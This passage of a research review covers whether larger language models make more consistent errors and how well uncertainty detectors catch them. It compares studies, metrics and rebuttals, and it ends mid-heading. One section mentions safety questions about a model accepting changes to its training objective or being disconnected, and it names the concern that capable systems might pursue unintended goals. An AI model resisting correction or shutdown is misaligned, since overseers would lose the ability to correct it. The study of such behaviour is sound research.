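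High-certainty errors also seem to be more than noise. In the experiments with the child and with Alice and Bob, Simhi and colleagues compared the questions that produced these errors after each introduction, using probability to measure certainty. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error in either setting did so in both. Random selections of the same number of errors overlapped by less than 4%. Still, almost three quarters of the high-certainty errors appeared in only one setting, so a model can be highly certain of a wrong answer and drop it when the surrounding text changes.

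A by-product of the knowledge test in *HACK* helps interpret the count by Tan and colleagues. Across three models and two question sets, 88% to 93% of the questions that produced at least one wrong answer in six tries produced no right answers. Some of those wrong answers presumably varied from one sample to the next, so not all are consistent errors. But at a low temperature and with short answers, inconsistent errors in models of this size mostly involve switching from one wrong answer to another. Sampling more often can reveal such errors but seldom produces the right answer.

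Simhi and colleagues found that Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its false answers as Gemma-2-9B, and in some cases slightly more certain. They suggested that the problem may become more pronounced as models grow. *HACK*, which used more natural requests, again found comparable levels but concluded only that such errors also exist in larger models. The more cautious reading seems right. One pair of models that differ threefold in size cannot establish a trend, and an answer counted as wrong only if the model knew the correct one, so the two models faced somewhat different questions. In the same experiments, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had a larger effect than size. About 20% of Mistral-7B's false answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-tuned version about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

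### More stable answers, right and wrong

Some of the rise in consistency probably isn't specific to errors. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) put each question to a model in several wordings with the same meaning and recorded whether each answer was marked right or wrong. A language model wrote the alternative wordings, about eight per question on one of the sets, and automatic checks discarded those that changed the meaning. The models answered without random sampling, so any change came from the wording. This test measures stability across wordings rather than agreement between samples, but if larger models give steadier answers of every kind, their results should be steadier here too.

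Their tests included six sizes of Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5. Averaged over four question sets, larger models were more accurate and changed their answers less often when the wording changed. The table gives results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Besides accuracy, it shows the percentage of questions on which at least two wordings received different marks, split by whether the model got the original wording right. "Not right" on TruthfulQA includes refusals to answer.

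| Qwen3 size (billions) | GSM8K accuracy | Mark changes, first answer right | Mark changes, first answer wrong | TruthfulQA accuracy | Mark changes, first answer right | Mark changes, first answer not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 62.7 | 64.1 | 66.3 | 20.4 | 58.6 | 53.1 |
| 1.7 | 83.1 | 43.6 | 63.1 | 16.9 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| 4 | 90.8 | 34.7 | 53.9 | 35.7 | 53.3 | 63.2 |
| 8 | 93.2 | 33.2 | 49.2 | 47.4 | 36.5 | 50.2 |
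| 14 | 94.6 | 28.0 | 41.5 | 62.6 | 34.6 | 42.0 |
| 32 | 94.2 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 65.2 | 31.6 | 40.7 |

On GSM8K, wrong answers became steadier with size, consistent with the hypothesis, but right answers became steadier still. The smallest model was almost equally unstable whether right or wrong, with a gap of 2 percentage points, while the gap for the largest model was 13 points. The trend was less regular on TruthfulQA, but the largest model was again steadier when right than when wrong, while the smallest was not. If agreement between samples behaves the same way, counting only consistent errors exaggerates the problem, because it leaves out the larger gain in consistent correct answers.

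The exact levels may be unreliable. When weighted by accuracy, the GSM8K columns imply that marks change on 65% of all questions for the smallest model and 29% for the largest, but the overall figures Faghih and colleagues give elsewhere are 48% and 16%. The rate falls by more than half in both cases, so the trend doesn't depend on which figures are correct. The wrong-answer column for the largest model is also based on only about 56 questions.

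More capable models aren't always steadier under rewording, either. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1 is more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini (38% against 16%), but rewording changed its marks on 30% of questions, compared with 18% for the smaller model. This is partly a floor effect. GPT-4.1-mini was wrong on 80% of the original questions, and a model that is nearly always wrong will usually be wrong on the reworded version too.

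#### Do the wrong answers match?

A question counts as stable in the table if every wording gets a wrong answer, even if the wrong answers are all different. For the mathematics sets, Faghih and colleagues also report how often the numerical answers differ, which makes it possible to estimate how often two wrong answers are the same. Let *P* be the average accuracy over all wordings, *B* the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get different marks, and *V* the chance that they get different answers, with all correct answers treated as one. Both wordings are wrong with probability 1 − *P* − *B*/2, and both are wrong with different answers with probability *V* − *B*. The chance that two wrong answers match is therefore

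$$1 - \frac{V - B}{1 - P - B/2}$$

For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, *P* is 0.583, *B* is 0.23 and *V* is 0.42, so two wrong answers match about 37% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, the values are 0.889, 0.09 and 0.11, and wrong answers match about 70% of the time. These estimates are rough. Because of rounding in the published figures alone, the larger model's rate could be anywhere from 55% to 85%, and both estimates are slightly too high because two random picks can land on the same wording. On MATH-500, a harder set, the same calculation gives 53% for the smallest model and 69% for the largest, but the rate doesn't rise steadily across the sizes in between.

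Even so, this supports the hypothesis with a newer family and a different kind of test. The larger model's wrong answers come from fewer questions, and it tends to settle on one answer to each of them. Rewording also corrects a smaller share of its GSM8K errors. When Qwen3-0.6B got the original wording wrong, at least one other wording produced the right answer 69% of the time, compared with 46% for Qwen3-32B. This share does not fall on TruthfulQA (30% for the smallest model and 36% for the largest), which is surprising because that set is built around misconceptions, where consistent errors would seem most likely.

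#### Fewer refusals

Larger models may also make more errors because they attempt more questions. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-0.6B declined to answer 90% of the original questions and got 10% wrong, while Qwen3-32B declined 28% and got 68% wrong. On TruthfulQA, accuracy more than tripled between the smallest and largest model, but the share of wrong answers fell only from 29% to 24%, because most of the new correct answers replaced refusals. Tan and colleagues removed refusals before counting consistent errors. If their larger models also refused less often, the level count would mean that the rate of consistent errors per attempted question fell. How often models refuse depends heavily on the prompt, so we can't tell from the Qwen3 figures whether this happened in Tan and colleagues' models.

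*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) also studies Qwen3, but it compares the probabilities a model gives to tokens with those of a reference model, Qwen3-14B. The paper predicts that as models grow, unevenness in the gap between the two sets of probabilities will account for more of the total error and concentrate in rare, extreme cases. In its experiments, the model's own uncertainty jumps at the first unsupported claim in an answer and halves within a token, while the gap to the reference model lasts longer. A detector that reads uncertainty from token probabilities would therefore have only a short stretch of text in which to catch the mistake. The paper's measure doesn't show whether another sample would contain the same mistake.

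### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers mark models' answers against reference answers, some of which are false, outdated or incomplete. A model that answers these questions correctly will be marked wrong, and it will probably give the same answer every time. More accurate models will be marked wrong in this way more often.

For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 reference answers are false. A small model knows the true answer to half of these 20 questions and gives it in every sample, which adds 10 to its count of consistent errors. A larger model does so for 90% of them, which adds 18. If the small model also makes 30 genuine consistent errors and the larger one makes 22, the total is 40 for both. Consistent errors would appear not to have declined, even though the genuine ones fell by more than a quarter. Detectors would also seem to fail on the true answers that were marked wrong, since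 a good detector should rate them as true.

This explanation would account for the pattern that Tan and colleagues found, including the slight rise, and their quality check doesn't rule it out. They manually reviewed 300 marks, but only to test whether the automatic grader had applied the reference answers correctly. They report no check of whether the reference answers were true. Some grading mistakes may also remain. The review disagreed with the grader on one mark in 300, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%. If, say, 5% of all answers were consistent errors and the 300 were a random selection of answers, grading mistakes could make up a third of the consistent errors at that upper limit, but at most 7% at the observed rate of 0.3%.

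The check in *HACK* has the same limit. The researchers read forty supposed errors and found one answer that was essentially right but did not match the reference exactly. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of such cases could be as high as 13%, and again the researchers compared answers only with the reference. Exact matching is a crude way to grade, so in the earlier paper Simhi and colleagues discarded doubtful cases, such as synonyms, answers that shared most of their word stems with the reference, and near-identical spellings. These deliberately strict rules removed between 10% and 45% of the supposed errors. Many of the discarded cases were probably real mistakes, but the range shows how much an error count can depend on the grading.

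Rewording a problem can also change what it asks. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks of Faghih and colleagues on 92.4% of GSM8K pairs, which suggests that up to one alternative wording in thirteen may have asked something different. Qwen3-32B answered 94.2% of the original problems correctly and averaged 88.9% across wordings. Some of the answers counted as extra errors may be correct for the changed question.

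The small overlap between models, however, is evidence against faulty references as the main explanation. If most of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors were true answers marked wrong because the reference was false, Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, should usually give the same answers and be marked wrong too. But only 9.6% of the errors recur in Llama-3.1-70B. If Llama-3.1-70B consistently gives the true answer on 80% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B is right and the reference is false, false references can account for at most 12% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors, since 80% of 12% is 9.6%. If it does so on only half of those questions, the limit is about 19%.

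The argument is weaker when a question has several acceptable answers and the reference lists only one, because two models may each give a different acceptable answer and so not share an "error". The argument also applies to a model in the middle of the size range. True answers marked as false become more common as accuracy rises, so they could make up a larger share of consistent errors in Qwen2.5-72B. People could answer the question directly by checking the largest models' consistent errors against the facts, not just against the reference.

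The experiments on known questions are less vulnerable to wrong reference answers. Simhi and colleagues included a question only if the model had first given the reference answer six times out of six. A model that knew the truth would rarely do this if the reference were false, so a later answer that differs from the reference is very likely a real mistake, or at worst another acceptable answer. Their work is therefore the stronger evidence that models make errors with high certainty, though its comparison of model sizes is much more limited than the one by Tan and colleagues.

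## Do larger models' errors become more varied on hard tasks?

Hägele and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a general shift to consistent errors. They split the errors of several models into bias and variance. On the hardest questions, variation between samples usually made up at least as large a share of the error in bigger models as in smaller ones. This share can rise even while a model repeats its wrong answers more reliably. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that resampling would expose more of a large model's mistakes on hard tasks, and it conflicts less with the counts by Tan and colleagues than it appears to.

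### The tests

Hägele and colleagues did the work in summer 2025, in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They wanted to know how very capable AI systems will fail. A system might steadily pursue a goal nobody intended, which would show up as bias, or it might be a "hot mess" that does something different each time, which would show up as variance.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters, all of which write out reasoning before they answer. Each model attempted every question at least 30 times. The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA and from MMLU, a large set of exam questions from which they took 100 in each of 57 subjects. The Qwen3 models picked one option per sample. In the main results for the other three, the model gave every option a probability,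 so a single answer could show uncertainty.

The programming tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in public software. The model tries to repair the code, and small automatic checks called unit tests show which parts of the repair work. If a test passes in a fraction *p* of runs, the mean error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the mean error, so here it equals *p*. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that a test that failed in one run passes in another. It can't distinguish two runs that fail the same test because of different bugs.

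Another set of questions was about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. In one version, the researchers removed the answer options, converted each free-text answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how widely the answers scattered. They measured only variance in this version because bias is hard to define without a target answer.

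### Size and difficulty

Hägele and colleagues studied how size interacts with difficulty by comparing the Qwen3 models on MMLU. They divided the questions into five equal groups by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. Accuracy was lower in the groups with longer reasoning, and questions that drew long reasoning from one model size tended to do so from the others. Human judgements of difficulty were less useful. On GPQA, the average reasoning length was about the same for the three categories that people had rated hardest.

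Accuracy rose with model size in every group, and fastest in the hardest one. Bias fell at a similar rate in all five groups, but variance fell quickly on easy questions and much more slowly on hard ones. The remaining errors on easy questions therefore became more consistent as models grew. In the hardest group, variance fell more slowly than bias, so error-incoherence rose. The researchers call this rise noisy, and elsewhere they describe error-incoherence in the hardest group as level or rising. They present the trends as lines on charts, so the directions are clearer than the amounts.

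Qwen3 showed the same pattern on GPQA. The researchers also tested Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, two families that are not built as reasoning models, after prompting them to reason step by step. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence rose with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. These results are harder to compare with Qwen3's because the marking program could not read some of the two families' answers, and the researchers counted each of those as an even split over all the options.

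Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, even though the larger models were more accurate.

#### Sorting by the largest model

Using the largest model to define difficulty may itself produce part of the split between easy and hard questions. Long reasoning goes together with varied answers, so the hard group will mainly contain questions on which the 32-billion-parameter model's answers vary, and the easy group questions on which they are consistent. A smaller model's answers probably vary on a partly different set of questions, so some that it answers consistently end up in the hard group and some that it answers inconsistently end up in the easy group. Even if every model size had the same overall mix of fixed and varying errors, error-incoherence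 would therefore appear to rise with size on hard questions and fall on easy ones.

Reasoning lengths correlate across model sizes, which limits this effect, but the reported rise isn't large or regular either. Sorting the questions by the smallest model's reasoning length, or by an unrelated model's, would show how much of the split remains.

False reference answers, discussed earlier, could also make a large model's errors on easy questions look more consistent than they are.

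### The synthetic task

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models from scratch to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. With *b* for the lowest point and a matrix *A* that makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others, the height at position *x* is

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top} A\,(x-b)$$

The training data came from an ordinary optimisation program that took downhill steps of fixed length on a bowl-shaped function, starting from 20,000 random points. The models, which had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict each step digit by digit. In the test, every model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, with each step beginning where the model's previous one had ended. The squared bias reflects how far the average end point lies from the function's minimum, and the variance reflects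 how widely the end points scatter.

As models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of their error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. Part of the trend arises because the smallest models at some point could no longer follow the correct path and stalled, which kept their variance low.

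This variance comes entirely from the different starting points. The models always chose the most likely token, so a second run from the same point would have ended in the same place. The experiment therefore can't show whether resampling would expose a larger model's errors.

### Longer reasoning, more varied errors

Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning far more consistently than it changed with model size. In the multiple-choice tests and on SWE-bench, models' errors varied more on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. The strength of this relationship differed between models. On SWE-bench, for example, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. Free-text answers to the safety questions also varied more after longer reasoning, with a few exceptions.

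Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split the samples for each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and the runs for each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half.

Longer reasoning may accompany the variation without causing it. A model may write more when it is already uncertain between options, and some wrong options may look plausible only after a long argument. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, which control how much a model may write before answering, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. We would expect it to rise if length alone made answers vary. The researchers suggest that a larger budget gives a model more room to notice and correct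 its mistakes.

Averaging several answers had a clearer effect. The researchers drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore reduces only the errors that vary from answer to answer.

### Criticism and replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) argues that the results on model size are mixed but lean towards more consistent errors in larger models. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. RobertM thinks the rises for Qwen3 look like noise. RobertM first claimed that errors became more consistent with size in almost every experiment, but after a reader objected, softened this to say that consistency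 rose or did not change in most experiments.

RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence", the paper's original name for its measure. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would score close to 1, although it would almost never be wrong. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would score 0. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The team later renamed the measure "error-incoherence", and their revised blog post describes its relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent".

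Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, apologised for sloppy passages in the blog post but defended the paper. He points out that error-incoherence rose robustly with intelligence in two of three settings, with mixed results in the third. He concludes only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less varied on a fixed task. He calls the relationship between error-incoherence and task length "extremely robust".

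Only the synthetic task and a small survey, which he first published in 2023, support him. In the survey, five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked the same list by coherence. Neither involves repeated answers from a language model, so only the mixed result is relevant to whether larger language models make more varied errors.

#### What the measure rewards

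A more basic problem emerged when Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, went back to the original data. They show that when each sample is a single option, the KL form of error-incoherence reduces to a simple approximation. For question *i*, let *m<sub>i</sub>* be the share of samples that give the most common answer and *g<sub>i</sub>* the share that give the correct one. Then

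$$\text{error-incoherence} \approx \frac{\sum_i (1 - m_i)}{\sum_i (1 - g_i)}$$

The measure divides the number of samples that differ from the model's most common answer by the number of wrong samples. When the most common answer is correct, these numbers are equal, so all the error on that question counts as variance, however few samples are wrong. The researchers tested this by running the original code on made-up answers. Eight right answers and one wrong one scored 1, while one right answer and eight identical wrong ones scored 0.125. As a model becomes more accurate, more questions resemble the first case, which can raise the measure even if the model's answers become more consistent.

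Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of variation to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions: the entropy of the answers, the chance that two samples disagree, the share of samples that differ from the most common answer, and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On all four measures, the largest model in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families gave less varied answers than the smallest, and the same was true on GPQA.

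This is compatible with the original calculation, in which variance also falls with size but more slowly than bias. Three of the four measures combine right and wrong answers, and the other covers only occasional slips, so all of them could fall merely because a larger model gets more questions reliably right. Their fall therefore doesn't prove that wrong answers become more consistent.

The finding on reasoning length stands up better to this criticism. Models are less accurate on questions they reason about for longer, and lower accuracy should reduce error-incoherence. Error-incoherence rose instead, so the effect of accuracy on the measure can't explain the increase.

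Some of the variation that Hägele and colleagues found on safety questions may have come from the questions themselves. Graham and colleagues argue that even a perfectly coherent model may give varying answers if a question is ambiguous or if the model has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions designed to avoid both problems and put each one 20 times to 16 chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the recent Claude Opus 5. Another model sorted the replies into incompatible positions. The average entropy was only 0.06, equivalent to about 1.06 equally common positions per question. In Hägele and colleagues' most striking example, Sonnet 4 switched between two options in almost every sample when asked about being disconnected, but they chose that example because its variance was among the highest.

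#### A different split by model size

*Reliability Scales Inversely* reports a similar trend after comparing models with a reference model token by token. It splits the error into bias, the square of the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities, and what it calls risk, the variance of that gap across candidate tokens. With Qwen3-32B as the reference, both terms shrank between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B, but bias shrank faster, so risk's share of the total error rose from 31% to 49%.

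Risk measures the spread between candidate tokens at one point in a text, not between complete answers, so its growth isn't direct evidence of how much resampled answers vary. The reference model also belongs to the same family as the models it is used to evaluate, so the gap may shrink with size partly because similar training makes the larger models resemble the reference.

### Compatibility with the counts of consistent errors

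Tan and colleagues counted consistent errors only among questions where the model's greedy answer was wrong. Hägele and colleagues' measure covers every wrong sample, including occasional errors on questions the model usually gets right. Two hypothetical models illustrate how much this difference matters. Each answers the same 100 hard multiple-choice questions many times. On some questions, the model is usually right, and when it is wrong, it always picks the same wrong option. On the rest, it is never right, and it usually gives one wrong answer but sometimes another.

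| Per 100 questions (invented) | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 50 questions, 80% of samples right | 90 questions, 90% of samples right |
| Usually wrong | 50 questions, 80% of samples give the same wrong answer | 10 questions, 95% of samples give the same wrong answer |
| Chance that two samples differ | 32% | 17% |
| Expected consistent errors (fifteen samples) | 1.8 | 4.6 |
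| Error-incoherence (KL) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Error-incoherence (Brier) | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The large model's answers are steadier on both kinds of question, and its consistent errors more than double. Error-incoherence still rises in both its Brier and KL forms, because there are few questions the large model usually gets wrong, so slips make up a larger share of its remaining error. The same pair of models could therefore produce both the pattern Tan and colleagues found and the one Hägele and colleagues found.

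Each measure suits a different way of using a model. Someone who takes one answer per question will get, on average, 60 wrong answers from the small model and 19 from the large one. Slips account for 10 of the 60 and 9 of the 19, so further samples would correct almost half of the large model's errors but only a sixth of the small model's. Someone who uses majority voting has already removed the slips and is left with errors that the small model repeats in 80% of samples and the large model in 95%.

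The studies also differ in ways unrelated to the formula. Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples in their prompts, which could raise error-incoherence at every size but would create an upward trend only if larger models were more sensitive to the examples. When they left the examples out for Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on GPQA, error-incoherence still tended to rise with size on the hardest questions, so the examples are unlikely to be the main cause. Sampling temperature is an even less likely cause, because the values were close, at 0.6 for Qwen3 and 0.5 in the counts by Tan and colleagues.

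The type of task probably matters more. Tan and colleagues used questions with short factual answers, which leave little room for random word choices to change the meaning. A long chain of reasoning involves many more of these choices, and any of them can change the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models' errors were more consistent on the MMLU questions that needed the least reasoning, so the two papers appear to disagree only on hard questions with long reasoning.

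It is still unclear whether larger models repeat their usual wrong answers more reliably on those questions. A direct test would compare how often a small model and a large model each repeat their own usual wrong answer on questions that both usually get wrong. Neither Hägele and colleagues nor Graham and colleagues report this comparison, although the samples already collected would allow it.

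## How well do detectors catch consistent errors, and does model size matter?

All four families of detector do worse on consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. Semantic entropy fails almost completely, while probes lose only part of their accuracy. It is much less clear whether detection gets harder as models grow, because most comparisons of model sizes mix the two types of error, and the largest comparison uses false answers that came from datasets rather than from the models.

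### Detection by type of error

Tan and colleagues tested detectors on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, using questions from SciQ and TriviaQA. They scored every detector separately on each type of error, with equal numbers of errors in the two tests. The table shows AUROCs for Llama on SciQ and averages over all eight combinations of model and question set.

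| Detector | Llama on SciQ, consistent errors | Llama on SciQ, inconsistent errors | Average, consistent errors | Average, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

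As explained earlier, semantic entropy fails on consistent errors almost by definition. Its AUROC is roughly half the share of correct answers whose samples all agree. The lowest score, 0.36 for Mistral on SciQ, would mean that samples differed in meaning for about 27% of that model's correct answers.

The other detectors also do worse on consistent errors, which is more informative because nothing in their design prevents them from catching these errors. For Llama on SciQ, the probe trained on the same question set rates a correct answer as more likely to be wrong than an error in about 8% of pairs when the error is inconsistent, and in 21% when it is consistent.

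#### Why the other detectors lose accuracy

Token probability's AUROC drops partly because of how the errors were selected, since a short answer that a model gives fifteen times usually has high token probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ and Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5, so the consistent errors tended to have higher token probabilities than the correct answers.

P(True) and probes have no such direct link to repeated sampling, so their losses are better evidence that consistent errors resemble correct answers in the model's computation. The average loss was 0.12 for P(True) and 0.10 for the probe trained on the same question set.

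The probe scores are also somewhat favourable, because Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type of error and tested it on that same type. A probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors might do worse on consistent ones. When the training examples came from the other question set, the average gap in scores between the two types widened from 0.10 to 0.14.

A model's own activations contain a useful signal for detecting consistent errors. In Tan and colleagues' results, the probe trained on the same question set did about as well on consistent errors (0.81) as P(True) did on inconsistent ones (0.79). They draw a stronger conclusion than these scores support, that the activations may not contain enough information to detect consistent errors, so they added activations from a second model.

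These tests may also exaggerate the difficulty for a user who keeps only unanimous answers. Some correct answers in the tests are ones on which the samples disagreed. Most detectors score such answers as more likely to be wrong, which lowers the AUROC. The user would have discarded them already and would need to separate unanimous wrong answers from unanimous right ones. Semantic entropy would score 0.5 on that task, and token probability would probably score above its average of 0.56. Tan and colleagues do not report this comparison.

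#### Could faulty reference answers explain the drop?

True answers that a faulty reference marks as wrong, discussed earlier, could also lower a detector's score. Suppose they make up a fraction *f* of the consistent errors and look just like other correct answers. If a detector has an AUROC of *A* on genuine errors, its measured score is

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-f)\,A + \frac{f}{2}$$

If genuine consistent errors were as easy to detect as inconsistent ones, the averages in the table imply that *f* would have to be about 25% for the probe trained on the same question set, 43% for P(True) and 75% for token probability. Under the assumptions made earlier, the small overlap between different models' consistent errors suggested a limit of 12% to 19% for Qwen2.5-14B. Faulty references could therefore explain much of the probe's drop, but less than half of the drop for P(True) and only about a quarter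 of the drop for token probability. They could explain somewhat more if detectors score correct answers that a model repeats every time as less likely to be wrong than the average correct answer.

#### What a larger share of consistent errors would do

Detectors would do worse overall if consistent errors became more common, even if those errors were no harder to recognise. Based on Llama's scores for each type of error on SciQ, a rise in the share of consistent errors from 20% to 50% would lower the overall AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.80 to 0.67. The AUROC of the probe trained on the same question set would fall only from 0.90 to 0.86. The shift would therefore matter much more to someone who relies on agreement than to someone who can train a probe on similar questions.

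#### Errors that only sound certain

An answer can sound certain without being consistent. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines an on-device model from Apple. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, so it could hardly be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. A classifier using only features visible to a reader, such as length, had an AUROC of 0.55 on confident answers, close to guessing.

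Sampling five answers still helped. On TriviaQA, agreement between the answers had an AUROC 0.19 higher than the best single-answer signal, which combined several confidence measures. On GSM8K, agreement scored 0.11 higher than response length, the best single-answer signal there. Many of this model's errors therefore sounded certain but changed from one sample to the next.

### Own errors and supplied errors

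Researchers can test a detector on answers the model produced, or on true and false answers from a dataset that the model is given to read. Dataset answers make it easier to compare model sizes because every model reads the same ones, whereas a larger model's own errors are fewer and fall on different questions. But a false answer from a dataset is neither a consistent nor an inconsistent error, because the model never gave it.

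Supplied errors also tend to be easier to spot. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) asked a model to verify its own answers and then wrong answers attributed to another candidate. The paper measures performance with *d′*, the distance between the average scores for right and wrong answers in units of their standard deviation. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with equal spread, the corresponding AUROC is

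$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the published values of *d′* with this conversion.

| Wrong answers to detect | *d′* | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 1.78 | 0.90 |
| Supplied, hard to reject | 2.57 | 0.97 |
| Supplied, easy to reject | 3.07 | 0.99 |
| Supplied, unrelated to the question | 5.08 | almost 1 |

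The paper attributes the trend to plausibility, with the model rejecting less plausible wrong answers more readily. The model's knowledge probably matters too. When it replaced a supplied wrong answer, its replacement was right 83% to 89% of the time, and the paper suggests that the model had already answered most of these questions correctly. Its own errors, by contrast, come from questions it had just got wrong. A test with supplied errors therefore largely measures whether a model can spot a mistake about something it knows.

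### Detection by model size

#### Early results

Older studies suggested that detection improves with size. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers better in larger versions of OPT, a family of models Meta released in 2022. For SimpleQA, published in 2024, OpenAI researchers asked several models each question many times. In the larger models, how often the most common answer came up was closer to how often it was right.

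Both results combine consistent errors with other errors, and the OPT models are far weaker than current ones. A model can also make consistent errors even when answer frequency closely matches accuracy. If a model always repeats its answer to each question in a group and is right on 95% of the questions, its calibration is nearly perfect for that group, but its answers to the other 5% are consistent errors.

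#### Consistent errors at two sizes

A more specific test of the hypothesis would measure AUROC on consistent errors alone at several sizes of the same model family. None of the newer size comparisons described below does this. The closest substitute is the pair of Qwen2.5 models that Tan and colleagues tested. The table shows AUROCs on consistent errors for every detector except semantic entropy.

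| Detector | SciQ, 7B | SciQ, 14B | TriviaQA, 7B | TriviaQA, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

On consistent errors, six of the eight scores are lower for the larger model. On inconsistent errors, five of the eight are higher. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The larger model is only twice the size of the smaller one, several of the changes are tiny, and Tan and colleagues give no margins of error.

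The two largest drops may also have other explanations. P(True) lost 0.09 on SciQ, but it lost almost as much on inconsistent errors, so the decline isn't specific to consistent ones. The probe trained on SciQ fell from 0.83 to 0.75, but its training data for the 14-billion-parameter model may have been too small or too noisy. A probe should normally do best on the question set it was trained on. With this model, the SciQ probe was barely better on SciQ's consistent errors than one trained on TriviaQA, and it was worse on the inconsistent errors (0.86 against 0.90).

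#### Own errors of both types

Other studies report detection scores at different model sizes, but for all errors combined. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy did slightly better on the larger model, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.64 against 0.61 on MMLU. Each difference is about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The paper's four other detectors scored lower on the larger model in six of eight comparisons.

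Differences between model families can be much bigger than this. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested semantic entropy on two compressed 3-billion-parameter models and found an AUROC of 0.69 for Llama-3.2 and 0.89 for Qwen2.5 on the same 200 TriviaQA questions. The 95% intervals are wide (0.50 to 0.86 for Llama and 0.80 to 0.96 for Qwen) because Llama answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen only 5. A trend based on one model per size could easily be noise of this kind.

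Probes do not get steadily better or worse at detecting models' own reasoning errors as model size increases. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes on the activations of models that write out their reasoning. The AUROC was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.67 at 7 billion parameters, 0.76 at 14 billion and 0.98 at 72 billion. The paper attributes the lower scores at 7 and 14 billion to how those models were trained rather than to their size.

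The same paper tests whether a probe merely detects hard questions by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem, which keeps difficulty constant. The wrong attempts still received significantly higher error scores. This test can't be used for consistent errors, because when every attempt at a problem gives the same wrong answer, there are no right attempts to compare. For those errors, a probe may only be detecting difficulty.

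#### Consistency checks on Phi-3

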